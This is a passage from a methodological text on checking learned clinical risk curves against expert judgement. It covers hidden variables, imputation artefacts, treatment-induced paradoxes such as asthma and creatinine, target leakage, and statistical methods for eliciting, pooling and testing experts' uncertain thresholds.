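| No breathing tube | 4.6% |
| Breathing tube | 13% |

Patients without tubes had low mortality (4.6 percent), as the clinicians expected. Mortality was 13 percent among patients with tubes, who made up about 60 percent of the group, so mortality in the whole group was close to 10 percent (0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 4.6 = 9.6). The model had partly learned which patients had tubes, so its range differed from the clinicians' judgment of what a high ratio means for the lungs.

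The file had no column for breathing tubes, but a model could still infer who had one from the other features. Guessing "tube" for every patient with a measured ratio and "no tube" for everyone else would be right about 79 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for always guessing "no tube". Gennatas and colleagues predicted tubes with 97 percent accuracy from the other features in MIMIC-III. An analyst who suspects a hidden variable can run the same test if a later release or a sample of paper records contains it. High accuracy shows only that the model could have used the variable. Comparing patients with and without tubes, as in the table, shows whether tubes explain the flag.

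The P/F ratio was also the most important feature both in a random forest that predicted deaths and in an analysis of the clinicians' answers. Comparing only feature importance would therefore have shown that the model and the clinicians agreed on the top feature.

### Finding filled-in values from the curve

In an additive model, such gaps can produce a narrow dip in risk, like the one Chang and colleagues found at 332. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* reports one at about 323 in MIMIC-II and explains why the unmeasured patients were mostly healthy. Doctors can check oxygen roughly by pinching a fingertip and watching how fast the colour returns. If it returns quickly, they often skip the blood measurement. The low risk is correct for these patients, but the model also assigns it to a patient whose measured ratio really is 323, who may be in danger. Test accuracy hardly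 suffers, because most of the patients at that value are healthy.

That paper counts 60 percent of the ratios as missing and gives a mean of 323.6. These figures differ from those of Gennatas and colleagues, although both papers used MIMIC-II. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, built an additive model with a small neural network for each feature, and in their version of the data both the mean and the dip were at 332. A dip that moves with the mean is unlikely to reflect lung function. A second sign, which Agarwal and colleagues also report, is that the risk at the mean jumps towards the level of patients who are healthy in that respect.

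*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* automates the search. Filling gaps with the mean leaves the mean unchanged, so the analyst knows which bin to inspect. To measure how sharply the curve bends there, the method compares the bin with its neighbours. For bins of equal width, the measure is proportional to

bend = score of the next bin − 2 × score of this bin + score of the previous bin

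The bend is 1.6 if three neighboring bins have scores of +0.5, −0.3 and +0.5, and 0 if the scores fall steadily from +0.6 to +0.5 to +0.4. An outlier detector then marks roughly the most extreme 5 percent of all bins. If it marks the bin at a feature's mean, this suggests that filling in missing values with the mean did harm. In MIMIC-II, the detector marked the bin at the mean for 4 of 13 continuous features, including one for heart rate where the spike was too small to notice by eye. The expected number would be less than one if bins at the mean were no more likely to be marked than others.

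Another test gives missing values their own code, such as −1, and refits the model. If the gaps are random, patients with that code should have average risk, so the code's contribution should be near zero. The analyst divides the contribution by its standard error and checks whether the result is too large to be chance. In simulations with 20 percent of values missing at random, this test gave a false alarm in 0.5 percent of datasets, compared with 7 percent for Little's test, the usual choice. But it detected non-random gaps in only 88.5 percent of the datasets that had them, while Little's test detected them in all.

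One can also train a model to predict which values are missing. For sodium and urea, the model reached AUCs of 98 and 99 percent. Its curves suggested that it could predict missing sodium values because they were often missing along with bilirubin, which is part of the same larger blood panel. Urea was missing more often in patients with a normal temperature, whose doctors may have seen less need for a blood test.

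More elaborate ways of filling in missing values can hide the problem. When the researchers used random forests or similar patients to estimate the missing ratios, the estimates were spread over a wide range and were too low for lungs that were probably healthy. The curve then understated the risk for ratios anywhere from 0 to 800, instead of dipping only at the mean. An analyst who checks only the mean would miss this, but comparing the curve with one from a model that codes missing values separately would expose it.

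The paper treats ratios near 1,000 as healthy, but these need checking too. Air pressure at sea level is about 760 mm Hg, and the oxygen pressure in the blood cannot exceed the oxygen fraction times the total pressure, so a true ratio must be below 760. Some rules that Gennatas and colleagues print include ratios above 2,000. Records with such ratios must contain an error, perhaps an oxygen setting recorded at a different time from the blood sample.

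### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A learned range can be dangerous even when every measurement is correct. In the 1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting which hospitalized pneumonia patients would die, based on their findings when they first presented (Cooper, 1997). If the predictions were good enough, doctors could send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and admit the others.

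In slides about the project, Caruana (2017) recalls that neural networks were the most accurate method, but that a program that learned readable rules had found a lower risk of death in patients with asthma. People with asthma tend to seek help sooner when they have trouble breathing. Doctors also consider them very high risk, so they treat them aggressively, often in intensive care. The patients in the data did well because of this care, which they would have lost if the model had been used to send them home.

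Suppose that 20 percent of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, compared with 11 percent of other patients. If intensive care reduces deaths among patients with asthma to 8 percent, the training data will contain only the 8 and 11 percent death rates. Any accurate model will then associate asthma with a lower risk of death. If a hospital uses that model to decide who can go home, patients with asthma who are sent home without intensive care will again face a risk of 20 percent or more.

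The researchers chose logistic regression over the more accurate networks. Logistic regression can learn the same pattern, but anyone can read its coefficient for asthma. Cooper (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, still stressed the importance of predicting as accurately as possible. Here, predicting past patients' outcomes more accurately would not have made the model safer for new patients.

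In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) returned to pneumonia with an additive model, whose curves let them recognize and remove surprising patterns. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that model also associated chest pain and heart disease with lower risk. The neural network had probably learned the same associations, but nobody knew because the rule learner had produced no rules about either condition.

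If treatment explains the apparent benefit of asthma, that benefit should shrink or reverse among patients who received the same care equally early. Testing this requires data on both the care and its timing. Hospital records may show who went to intensive care, but they are less likely to show how long each patient waited before seeking help. Adjusting only for intensive care could therefore leave part of the apparent benefit in place.

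### Round numbers in the risk curve

Treatment can also distort part of a curve. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for places where doctors start treating at a memorable number. Suppose each extra unit of a substance in the blood adds 4 percentage points to an untreated patient's risk of death, and treatment holds the risk at 12 percent whatever the level. Doctors should then start treating at level 3, where the two risks are equal. The last two columns of this invented example show the recorded risk if all doctors start at 5, and if they start gradually, treating a quarter of patients at 4, half at 5, three-quarters at 6 and everyone at 7.

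| Level | Untreated | Treated | All start at 5 | Gradual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 16% | 12% | 16% | 15% |
| 5 | 20% | 12% | 12% | 16% |
| 6 | 24% | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 7 | 28% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

If treatment starts at a strict threshold of 5, the recorded risk climbs towards 20 percent just below 5 and then drops immediately to 12 percent. If treatment starts gradually, the recorded risk forms a hump. In both cases, a patient at 4 has a higher recorded risk than a patient at 7, although the untreated risk is much higher at 7. Lengerich and colleagues call such a fall "counter-causal", and their simulations produced both shapes under several assumptions about how treatment works.

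They then searched four sets of hospital records with EBMs. One had 46 features and covered pneumonia patients from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The others were three releases of the Boston intensive care data, MIMIC-II (24,509 hospitalizations), MIMIC-III (27,349) and MIMIC-IV (76,540). They refitted each model to 100 bootstrap samples to obtain uncertainty bands.

Their test for a jump replaces the step in the curve with a straight line between the neighbouring points and asks which version fits the patients' outcomes better:

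T = log-likelihood with the step − log-likelihood with the straight line

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed outcomes, so a positive T favours a jump. Suppose 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of patients die in four equally spaced groups of 100. The step matches these rates exactly, while a straight line might give 28.75, 26.25, 23.75 and 21.25 percent. T is then 0.84, so the outcomes are only about 2.3 times as probable under the step as under the line. With 1,000 patients in each group, T is 8.4 and the outcomes are about 4,500 times as probable under the step. Small datasets therefore offer little evidence about whether a curve jumps or merely rises steeply.

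The method finds paradoxical falls by searching for points where the curve switches between rising and falling. It reports only peaks, because a valley is usually a healthy range, as with heart rate. Unlike the direction test described earlier, this search doesn't require an expert to state a direction first, so it can be used to find parts of the curve to ask an expert about.

In the pneumonia data, risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mm Hg. It also rose rapidly as blood urea nitrogen went from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then levelled off. Several long-term conditions seemed protective even after the model accounted for the other features. A history of asthma lowered the predicted odds of death by 20 percent, chronic lung disease by 18 percent and a history of chest pain by more than 30 percent. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10 percent, asthma would lower the estimate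 to 8.2 percent. Refitting with another type of model would not have removed these effects.

### The creatinine peak

Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, so doctors expect risk to rise with it. In MIMIC-IV, the risk of death was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL, then fell so sharply that patients with severely raised creatinine had a lower estimated risk than patients with healthy levels. An expert who believes risk never falls as creatinine rises would flag this curve.

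Lengerich and colleagues found in the treatment records that use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for very ill patients, rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. They suggest that the extra care protected the patients with the worst values and might also help patients with lower ones. They found a similar pattern for sodium. Risk began to fall at 150 mEq/L, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145.

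These matches make treatment a plausible explanation but do not prove it. Many people with very high creatinine have had kidney failure for years and were on dialysis before they arrived. Some may be in intensive care for a less dangerous reason than a patient whose kidneys have just failed. The curve would then fall even if dialysis in intensive care saved nobody. Comparing patients with new and long-standing kidney failure would help separate these explanations. To find out whether earlier dialysis saves lives, researchers would have to assign patients to it and follow them. Lengerich and colleagues also call for prospective studies and note that intensive care data may not represent other settings.

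The researchers also compared the three MIMIC releases to see how medical practice had changed. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 faded over time, as did the steep rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen, but a jump at age 80 remained. The researchers attribute the changes partly to better care. This is reasonable, since a jump at exactly 50 suggests a treatment threshold, which doctors can change, rather than a biological effect. However, some of the smoothing may come from the recoding of features between MIMIC-II and MIMIC-III. A stronger test would compare patients from different years whose records were processed the same way.

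A threshold is not always a sign of treatment. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist* argues that the "optimal" cut-offs in published studies often just mark the middle of the sample. Similarly, a small decision tree can split at one value even when risk rises smoothly. Before looking for a treatment that starts at that value, the analyst should fit a more flexible curve and check whether risk jumps there.

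### When the outcome changes the feature

Treatment changes the outcome after the feature is measured. In target leakage, the outcome or its diagnosis changes the feature, so a model can appear to predict an outcome that has already happened.

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (September 2026), Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues audited models built on an American health survey. Papers that use this survey to model heart disease often report an AUC of about 0.89. The audit used data from 442,067 respondents in 2022, of whom 5.68 percent said they had had a heart attack. The researchers trained ten kinds of model, from logistic regression to large pretrained networks, on progressively smaller sets of features. They chose which features to remove before fitting any models.

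| Features available | Number | AUC across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.8905 to 0.8933 |
| Without a diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and without a chest scan | 37 | 0.8395 to 0.8440 |
| Also without an earlier stroke | 36 | 0.8309 to 0.8362 |
| Only what people can report without a clinician's involvement | 15 | 0.8178 to 0.8225 |

Removing the first two features lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, while the choice of model changed it by less than 0.005. The area under the precision-recall curve fell further, from 0.41–0.43 to 0.26–0.27. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that a model given information about a respondent's angina is reproducing a medical record instead of screening for heart attacks.

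That conclusion goes a little further than the experiment, because removing any strong predictor lowers the AUC, whether or not it leaks. Angina is chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart, and it often comes before a first heart attack. The survey asks whether people have ever had either, so it cannot show which came first. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from real prediction rather than leakage. The uniform drop does show that the high published figures depend more on these two features than on the algorithm. To identify leakage, an analyst needs dates, or at least someone who knows when each feature enters the record.

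Leakage is hard to catch with a range check because the range often looks right. Any cardiologist would agree that angina counts towards a prediction of heart attack. Features less directly related to the diagnosis may reveal the leakage. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suspect that the time since a person's last check-up still carries some leaked information. People who have had a heart attack probably see their doctors more often, so a model could learn that a recent check-up counts towards having had one. An expert would flag that range, and this explanation for it should prompt a search for other features that change after a diagnosis.

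When the researchers refitted the EBM to the 2023 survey without the two suspect features, its curves matched those from 2022 within their uncertainty bands. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for those curves, but it does not rule out a leaking question, which would probably leak in the same way each year.

### Few patients, or an algorithm that favours jumps

Agarwal and colleagues shade their plots by the number of patients and overlay the curves of many refitted networks to show where a curve is based on only a few patients. The curves spread apart in those places. If the spread at a strange dip is as large as the dip itself, the analyst should look for more data before looking for a medical explanation.

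Some doubtful cases are harder to settle. Agarwal and colleagues found small jumps in the risk curve for systolic blood pressure at 175, 200 and 225, and thought that doctors probably start stronger treatments at those values. But Chang and colleagues had seen tree-based models produce a jump at 225 even when the true curve was smooth. Agarwal and colleagues used neural networks, but with special units that make sharp jumps easier to learn. On MIMIC-II, networks with ordinary units produced smoother curves and had practically the same AUC, about 0.829, so accuracy gives no reason to believe the jumps are real. Treatment records could support them by showing that doctors changed what they did at those pressures.

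Risk dropped near a bilirubin of 35 and at a carbon dioxide level of 37. Agarwal and colleagues leave both drops unexplained and recommend further investigation. An analyst should be willing to record "cause unknown" in such cases, because a confident but wrong explanation would close a flag that still needs investigation.

### Ranges that looked wrong and may be right

In the model that Agarwal and colleagues trained on MIMIC-II, patients with AIDS had a lower risk of dying in intensive care than other patients. Doctors consulted by the researchers judged this pattern to be probably correct, even though it looks like the asthma case. AIDS is more treatable than many of the conditions that bring people to intensive care, so someone admitted because of AIDS is less likely to have one of the deadlier problems.

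A learned range can seem implausible when the expert has a different comparison group in mind from the one in the model's data. Most doctors asked whether AIDS raises the risk of death would compare people with and without AIDS in general, and answer yes. But the model is trained only on patients ill enough for intensive care. If 8 percent of those with AIDS die and 12 percent of the others do, AIDS will lower the predicted risk of death, even though it makes people in general more likely to die. Asking the doctors specifically about intensive care patients may resolve the disagreement without any change to the model.

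The doctors' explanation is only probably correct. They were explaining a result they had already seen, and the reviewers in Münster noticed how readily they invented reasons for a curve. The explanation also assumes that AIDS was the reason for admission. According to Gennatas and colleagues, the AIDS feature in MIMIC-II comes from diagnosis codes that staff assign at discharge, so a patient with AIDS who was admitted after a car crash could have the same code. Patients who died quickly might also have received fewer codes, which would leak the outcome into the feature and make AIDS look safer. An analyst could test the explanation by separating the patients with AIDS by their reason for admission, and by checking whether the pattern holds in a hospital that records diagnoses on arrival.

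Even if the explanation is right, it applies only to patients who are already in intensive care. If a hospital used the same model to decide who needs an intensive care bed, AIDS would lower a patient's priority because earlier patients with AIDS had survived there.

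## When the expert's range is uncertain or wrong

The comparisons so far have mostly treated the expert's threshold as an exact number. Suppose an expert says that the risk of diabetes climbs at a glucose of 140 mg/dL, and the model's curve climbs at 128. The model hardly conflicts with her estimate if she would have accepted anything from 120 to 160, but it does if she would have accepted only 134 to 146. An analyst who records only "140" can't tell which is the case. Recording her confidence helps, but experts are often overconfident, and some are wrong.

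### A distribution over the threshold

An analyst can record an expert's uncertainty as a probability distribution, which shows how likely the expert thinks each possible threshold is. The simplest choice is the bell-shaped normal distribution, which needs only a mean and a standard deviation. It puts about 68 percent of the probability within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 percent within two.

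Few doctors can state a standard deviation, but they can divide a scale into parts that seem equally likely. The analyst first asks for a median, then for a lower and an upper quartile, so that the three values split the scale into four equally likely parts. For a normal distribution,

standard deviation = (upper quartile − lower quartile) / 1.35

Quartiles of 133 and 147 give a standard deviation of about 10, and quartiles of 138 and 142 give about 3.

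Asking an expert for a threshold also assumes that one exists. If risk rises smoothly with glucose, no single value is the threshold, and two experts who answer 125 and 150 may agree about how risk rises. An analyst who suspects this can ask for a count instead, such as how many of 100 women with a glucose of 130 to 139 will develop diabetes within five years.

### The Sheffield framework

O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes the Sheffield framework, a protocol for obtaining one distribution from a group of about four to eight experts. A facilitator takes them through these steps:

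1. Collect the relevant evidence in a dossier, train the experts with a practice question, and agree on an exact definition of the quantity.
2. Ask each expert to write down privately a lower and an upper limit. A true value outside them should be so surprising that the expert would suspect a mistake in the report of it.
3. Ask for the median, and then for the quartiles.
4. Reveal everyone's answers and have the experts explain their reasons.
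5. Ask the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, and fit a distribution to the answer.

The expert gives the limits first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The limits have no stated probability because people seem to treat "95 percent" as another way of saying "very likely". O'Hagan illustrates this with an experiment on his course participants. He asked them to imagine driving a taxi to Heathrow Airport, a journey that usually takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95 percent confident of not exceeding, and others a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but the result suggests that quartiles are a safer basis for a standard deviation.

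With the imaginary observer in the last step, the experts don't have to pretend to agree, but a group can still become too confident by seeking consensus. In 2014 O'Hagan led five experts in forecasting the change by 2035 in the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in Britain. The group put the probability of a rise above 4 percent at 0.2, although only one of the five had privately put it below 0.25. O'Hagan says that the experts had reasons, but the written record omits them, so a reader can't judge whether the discussion justified the lower figure.

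### Cooke's classical model

The classical model, which Roger Cooke and his colleagues first proposed in 1988, keeps the experts' answers separate and tests how good they are. As Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity of interest and for a set of calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For a diabetes model, a calibration question might be what share of women in an unpublished clinic audit had a two-hour glucose above 140. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because experts answer them no better than other people, and the results don't predict how well experts perform in their own field.

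The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how well the true answers fit the expert's percentiles. Someone who gives 90 percent ranges for ten questions should expect one true answer to fall outside. If her ranges are as reliable as she claims, larger numbers of misses are unlikely:

| True answers outside her ranges | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% |
| 4 of 10 | 1% |
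| 5 of 10 | 0.2% |

The full score also depends on where the answers fall inside the ranges, so an expert whose medians are always too low will score badly even if her ranges contain every answer.

The second score, information, rewards narrow ranges. For the share of a population exposed to a hazard, a range of 5 to 10 percent is more informative than one of 3 to 90 percent. The model multiplies the two:

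combined score = statistical accuracy × information

Within a study, information typically varies by a factor of about three, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges. For example, an expert with an accuracy of 0.4 and an information score of 1 has a combined score of 0.4, while one with an accuracy of 0.004 and an information score of 3 has a combined score of 0.012. In a weighted average of their distributions, the first expert gets 97 percent of the weight. The model also sets a cut-off for accuracy, and experts below it get no weight.

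Researchers used this method to estimate the damage from invasive species that ships had carried into the Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 calibration questions, and their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. The method gave weight to only two of the specialists. The weighted combination of those two had an accuracy score of 0.928, compared with 0.044 for an equal average of all nine. Both gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equal average's 90 percent ranges were 34 percent wider.

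The comparison is biased toward the weighted version because the same questions set the weights and measured the result. Colson and Cooke report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies on this kind of test. They add that a true test on the quantities of interest is rarely possible.

O'Hagan thinks it unwise to describe uncertainty with the 5th and 95th percentiles, and objects that a weighted average of distributions doesn't represent anyone's belief. Colson and Cooke counter that group discussion can fail to overcome bad group dynamics. No experiment has settled which protocol is more accurate, because that would require many experts and questions whose true values later become known. A range check with one or two clinicians rarely justifies using either protocol in full, but an analyst can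 still ask each clinician privately for quartiles and include some calibration questions.

### How often experts are too sure

People's 90 percent intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time, according to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). O'Hagan cites studies in which perhaps as few as 65 percent of the 95 percent intervals contained the true value.

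Established specialists often score badly too. In the 33 classical-model studies from 2006 to March 2015, Colson and Cooke found that 87 of 320 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a fifth of the studies had no expert above 0.05. Low scores can come from biased medians as well as narrow ranges, so these figures don't measure overconfidence alone. Asking colleagues whom to trust doesn't solve the problem, since peer rankings in six expert panels followed years of experience and publication records but not performance.

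The psychological results should be read with caution, because researchers may pick questions with surprising answers, which would make reasonable intervals look too narrow. O'Hagan also notes that experts who fear the consequences of a mistake may give intervals that are too wide. McKenzie and his co-authors say earlier findings are mixed on whether experts are as overconfident as novices. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that a particular clinician is overconfident, but can calculate how much it would matter if she were. If her 90 percent intervals would contain the true value only half the time, and her errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 2.4 times what her intervals imply (1.645/0.674).

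### Prior-data conflict

Bayesian statistics combines data with a prior, a distribution that describes what someone believed before seeing the data. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) says that the two conflict when the prior puts most of its probability on possibilities under which the data would be surprising. In a range check, the expert's distribution for the threshold is the prior, and the threshold estimated from the patient records serves as the data.

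The check works out what estimate the expert should have expected, and then how far into the tails of that expectation the actual one lies. Two things could move the estimate away from her mean: her own uncertainty about the threshold, and the chance involved in sampling patients. With normal distributions,

gap = |data estimate − expert's mean| / √(expert's standard deviation² + standard error²)

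p-value = 2 × [1 − Φ(gap)]

Here Φ(gap) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below the gap. A gap above 1.96 gives a p-value below 5 percent. Dividing by the expert's standard deviation alone would exaggerate the conflict, because the estimate from the data is uncertain too.

The same idea works for counts, so it can be used when an expert has predicted how many patients in a bin will fall ill. Evans and Moshonov give an example with ten observations and a prior that has a mean of 20 percent and lies mostly below 50 percent. The p-value is about 0.0001 if nine of the ten are positive, which is a clear conflict, and 0.74 if one is.

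The check assumes that the statistical model describes how the data arose. Evans and Moshonov therefore recommend testing the model first, and see no point in looking for prior-data conflict if the model fails. In a range check, that means looking for miscoded and filled-in values before concluding that the expert's range conflicts with the patient data.

### One disagreement, two levels of confidence

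Suppose the records put the glucose threshold at 128, with a standard error of 5, and the expert puts it at 140. The analyst could also combine the two sources into a pooled estimate, which weights each by its precision, the inverse of its squared uncertainty:

pooled estimate = (expert's mean / expert's standard deviation² + data estimate / standard error²) / (1 / expert's standard deviation² + 1 / standard error²)

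Everything then depends on the expert's standard deviation:

| | Unsure expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10 | 3 |
| Expected spread of the data estimate | √(10² + 5²) = 11.2 | √(3² + 5²) = 5.8 |
| Gap | 12 / 11.2 = 1.07 | 12 / 5.8 = 2.06 |
| p-value | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Flag at 5 percent | no | yes |
| Expert's share of the weight | 20% | 74% |
| Pooled estimate | 130.4 | 136.8 |

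Pooling is a poor way to settle a flag, because it can carry an expert's overconfidence into the estimate. If the confident expert's standard deviation should have been 2.4 times as large, or about 7.3, the gap would be 1.35 and the pooled estimate 131.8 mg/dL. Her overconfidence therefore creates the flag and moves the pooled estimate 5 mg/dL towards her own. It also makes the pooled estimate look more precise, with a standard deviation of 2.6, compared with 4.5 with the unsure expert. With the confident expert, the 95 percent interval runs from 131.8 to 141.9 and excludes the 128 from the records.

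Evans and Moshonov suggest checking whether a conflict matters in practice by comparing the result with one that ignores the expert. The difference is 2.4 mg/dL with the unsure expert and 8.8 with the confident one. They also recommend collecting more data. Four times as many patients would roughly halve the standard error to 2.5. If the estimate stayed at 128, the confident expert's gap would grow to 3.07, making the conflict more certain, but the pooled estimate would fall to 132.9, so the conflict would matter less.

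However, more data won't show that a vague expert is wrong. As the sample grows, the standard error shrinks to zero and the gap approaches the distance between the expert's mean and the truth, in units of her standard deviation. If the true threshold is 128, the unsure expert's p-value approaches 0.23, so the check would probably never find a conflict. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026), which uses the same check for a problem in particle physics, cites a proof of a more general version of this result.

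An expert who learns of a flag may widen her range until it disappears. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns against making a prior vaguer to avoid conflict, because this biases the analysis in another way. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) allows an analyst to work through a hierarchy of progressively weaker priors until the conflict goes away, but considers no method definitive.

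The formula can be inaccurate for learned thresholds, because thresholds from refitted models often jump between a few bin edges instead of following a bell curve. In that case, the analyst can run a simulation that draws a threshold from the expert's distribution, adds a random error from the bootstrap, and repeats this 10,000 times to see how often the result is at least as far from 140 as 128 is. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) points out that the 2006 check can also depend on how the data are summarized, so using the logarithm of glucose might change a borderline result. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) offers an alternative that avoids this dependence.

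### When averaging hides two camps

Suppose half of a panel puts the glucose threshold at 126 and the other half at 154, all with a standard deviation of 3. The average is 140, which no expert on the panel believes is right. If the threshold estimated from the records is also 140, with a standard error of 5, it matches the panel's average exactly, even though each expert's own threshold has a gap of 2.40 and would raise a flag.

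The method of averaging matters too. Averaging the experts' distributions produces one with peaks at 126 and 154, so anyone who plots it will see that the experts disagree. Averaging their percentiles produces a narrow distribution with a single peak at 140 and a standard deviation of 3, which hides the disagreement and makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Some researchers prefer the second method because it concentrates the result around the median, but Colson and Cooke say that it performs substantially worse.

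When experts fall into two camps, the analyst can compare the model's range with each camp's, without combining them into a single distribution, and ask the experts why they differ. One camp may be thinking of fasting glucose, or of a different outcome, and correcting that misunderstanding could remove the split. If the split persists, the record should show both ranges. Anyone using a model that matches only one camp's range ought to know that medical experts dispute that range.

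### Ranking experts by their fit to the data

Another response to disagreement is to ask whose belief fits the data best. Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2017), in *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs*, do this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much information is lost when one distribution stands in for another. For a data distribution p and an expert's distribution q,

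KL(p, q) = ∫ p(θ) ln[p(θ) / q(θ)] dθ

The data agreement criterion compares the expert with a benchmark who knows almost nothing, such as a flat distribution over all possible values:

criterion = KL(data, expert) / KL(data, benchmark)

A score of 0 means the expert's distribution matches the data exactly. A score above 1 means her distribution is more misleading than the benchmark, which counts as a conflict.

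Veen and colleagues had four directors of a large financial institution predict average turnover per professional for the first quarter of 2016. The actual average was about 2.29 on the rescaled figures that the researchers published.

| Director | Prediction | Standard deviation | Criterion | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.07 | 1.12 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 0.11 | 2.26 | 4 |
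| 4 | 2.35 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1 |

The second director's prediction was slightly better than the first's, but his or her greater confidence turned an acceptable score into a conflict.

The choice of benchmark affects which experts count as in conflict. In the glucose example, a flat benchmark from 100 to 200 mg/dL gives the unsure expert a score of 0.66 and the confident one 5.3, so only the confident expert is in conflict. Narrowing the benchmark to 100 to 150 mg/dL raises the scores to 1.17 and 9.5, which puts both in conflict. The experts' ranking stays the same, as Veen and colleagues say it should with any uninformative benchmark.

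A more serious problem is that experts rank higher for agreeing with the data even when the data are wrong. Veen and colleagues claim that the ranking reflects expertise only "given unbiased and unpolluted data". Their own data probably met that condition, because they were the actual turnover figures for the 104 professionals. The Boston intensive care records did not, because they contained miscoded coma scores. A clinician who said that patients with the lowest scores had only a moderate risk of death would have ranked above colleagues who knew these patients are gravely ill.

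Using this ranking to choose an expert for a range check would also be circular if the ranking were based on the model's own training data. The top-ranked expert would be the one who agreed most with that data, and so would find little to question in a model fitted to it. Calibration questions avoid this problem if their answers come from another source.

### Guidelines for other patients

An expert may be certain of a number that applies to something else. For example, the limits in the public-health rules for the Pima data are probably fasting limits. A doctor could state them with a tiny standard deviation because she has read them many times, but she would be certain only of what the guideline says.

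O'Hagan recommends splitting a difficult quantity into parts that the expert can judge separately, a technique he calls elaboration. In the forecast of long-term illness, the parts were the future population, the current rate of illness and the change in that rate. An analyst can similarly ask how sure the expert is of the guideline's threshold, and then how far the threshold might differ in the model's population. If the standard deviations are 3 and 8 and the two parts are independent, the total standard deviation is √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5. The gap in the glucose example then falls from 2.06 to 1.21, and the flag disappears. If the expert expects the threshold to be lower in this population, the analyst should move the mean as well. If the guideline and the model concern different outcomes, such as diabetes today and diabetes within five years, the analyst should ask the expert a new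 question instead of widening the distribution.

### Experts who share the model's mistake

A range check is most informative when the expert's knowledge comes from a different source than the model's training data, but often it doesn't. O'Hagan warns that experts give more weight to recent evidence and to evidence they helped to produce, because it comes to mind easily. A doctor who has spent years in one hospital has seen how its patients do after its treatments, and the model's training data records much the same outcomes. If the hospital starts a treatment at a creatinine of 3 mg/dL, patients above that level may do better, and the doctor could come to regard those levels as less dangerous than they would be without treatment. Similarly, a loan officer never sees how refused applicants would have repaid their loans, and the lender's files don't record it either.

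The formulas assume that the expert's errors are independent of the errors in the data, so they also give misleading results when the expert and the model have learned from the same patients. Suppose the true glucose threshold is 140, but the same distorted records have led both the model and the expert to 128, each with a standard deviation of 5. The gap is zero, and the pooled estimate has a standard deviation of 3.5 because the calculation counts the same patients twice. The wrong threshold then looks better established than it would from either source alone.

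The analyst should therefore ask the expert where her number comes from, and look for an expert who works somewhere with different treatments and records. In the study by Gennatas and colleagues, clinicians in San Francisco judged rules from a Boston hospital, so they were unlikely to have absorbed that hospital's ways of coding data. An outside expert only reduces the problem, because doctors everywhere may share the same training.

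### Explanations that come after the answer

An expert who sees the model's range first may shift her own towards it. O'Hagan demonstrated this effect, called anchoring, with about 180 people on ten courses. He asked them for the probability that the number of Muslims in the 2011 census of England and Wales was above 8 million, and the probability that it was above 2 million, in random order. Those who saw the larger number first gave higher probabilities on average for both questions, and this happened in nine of the ten courses. A model's threshold might well influence an expert more than these numbers did, because it looks like a finding, while they carried no information.

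Experts can also keep their own range but talk themselves out of an objection. The Münster reviewers noticed this tendency in themselves, and it may also have led to the doctors' explanation of the AIDS result. Plausible reasons are easy to find. Gennatas and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which colon cancer screening and abnormal breast findings both correlated strongly with the risk of stroke, with no apparent clinical justification. Someone asked to explain the link could quickly suggest that people who have these tests are older or see their doctors more often. Either could be true, but thinking of an explanation easily isn't evidence for it.

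An explanation is useful when it predicts something the analyst hasn't yet checked. For example, if age explains the link between screening and stroke, the link should shrink among people of the same age. The analyst could also mix a few reversed curves into the review. If the expert explains those just as fluently, the expert's explanations of the real curves aren't very informative. No study has tested this control for range checks.

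### Wrong ranges that look familiar

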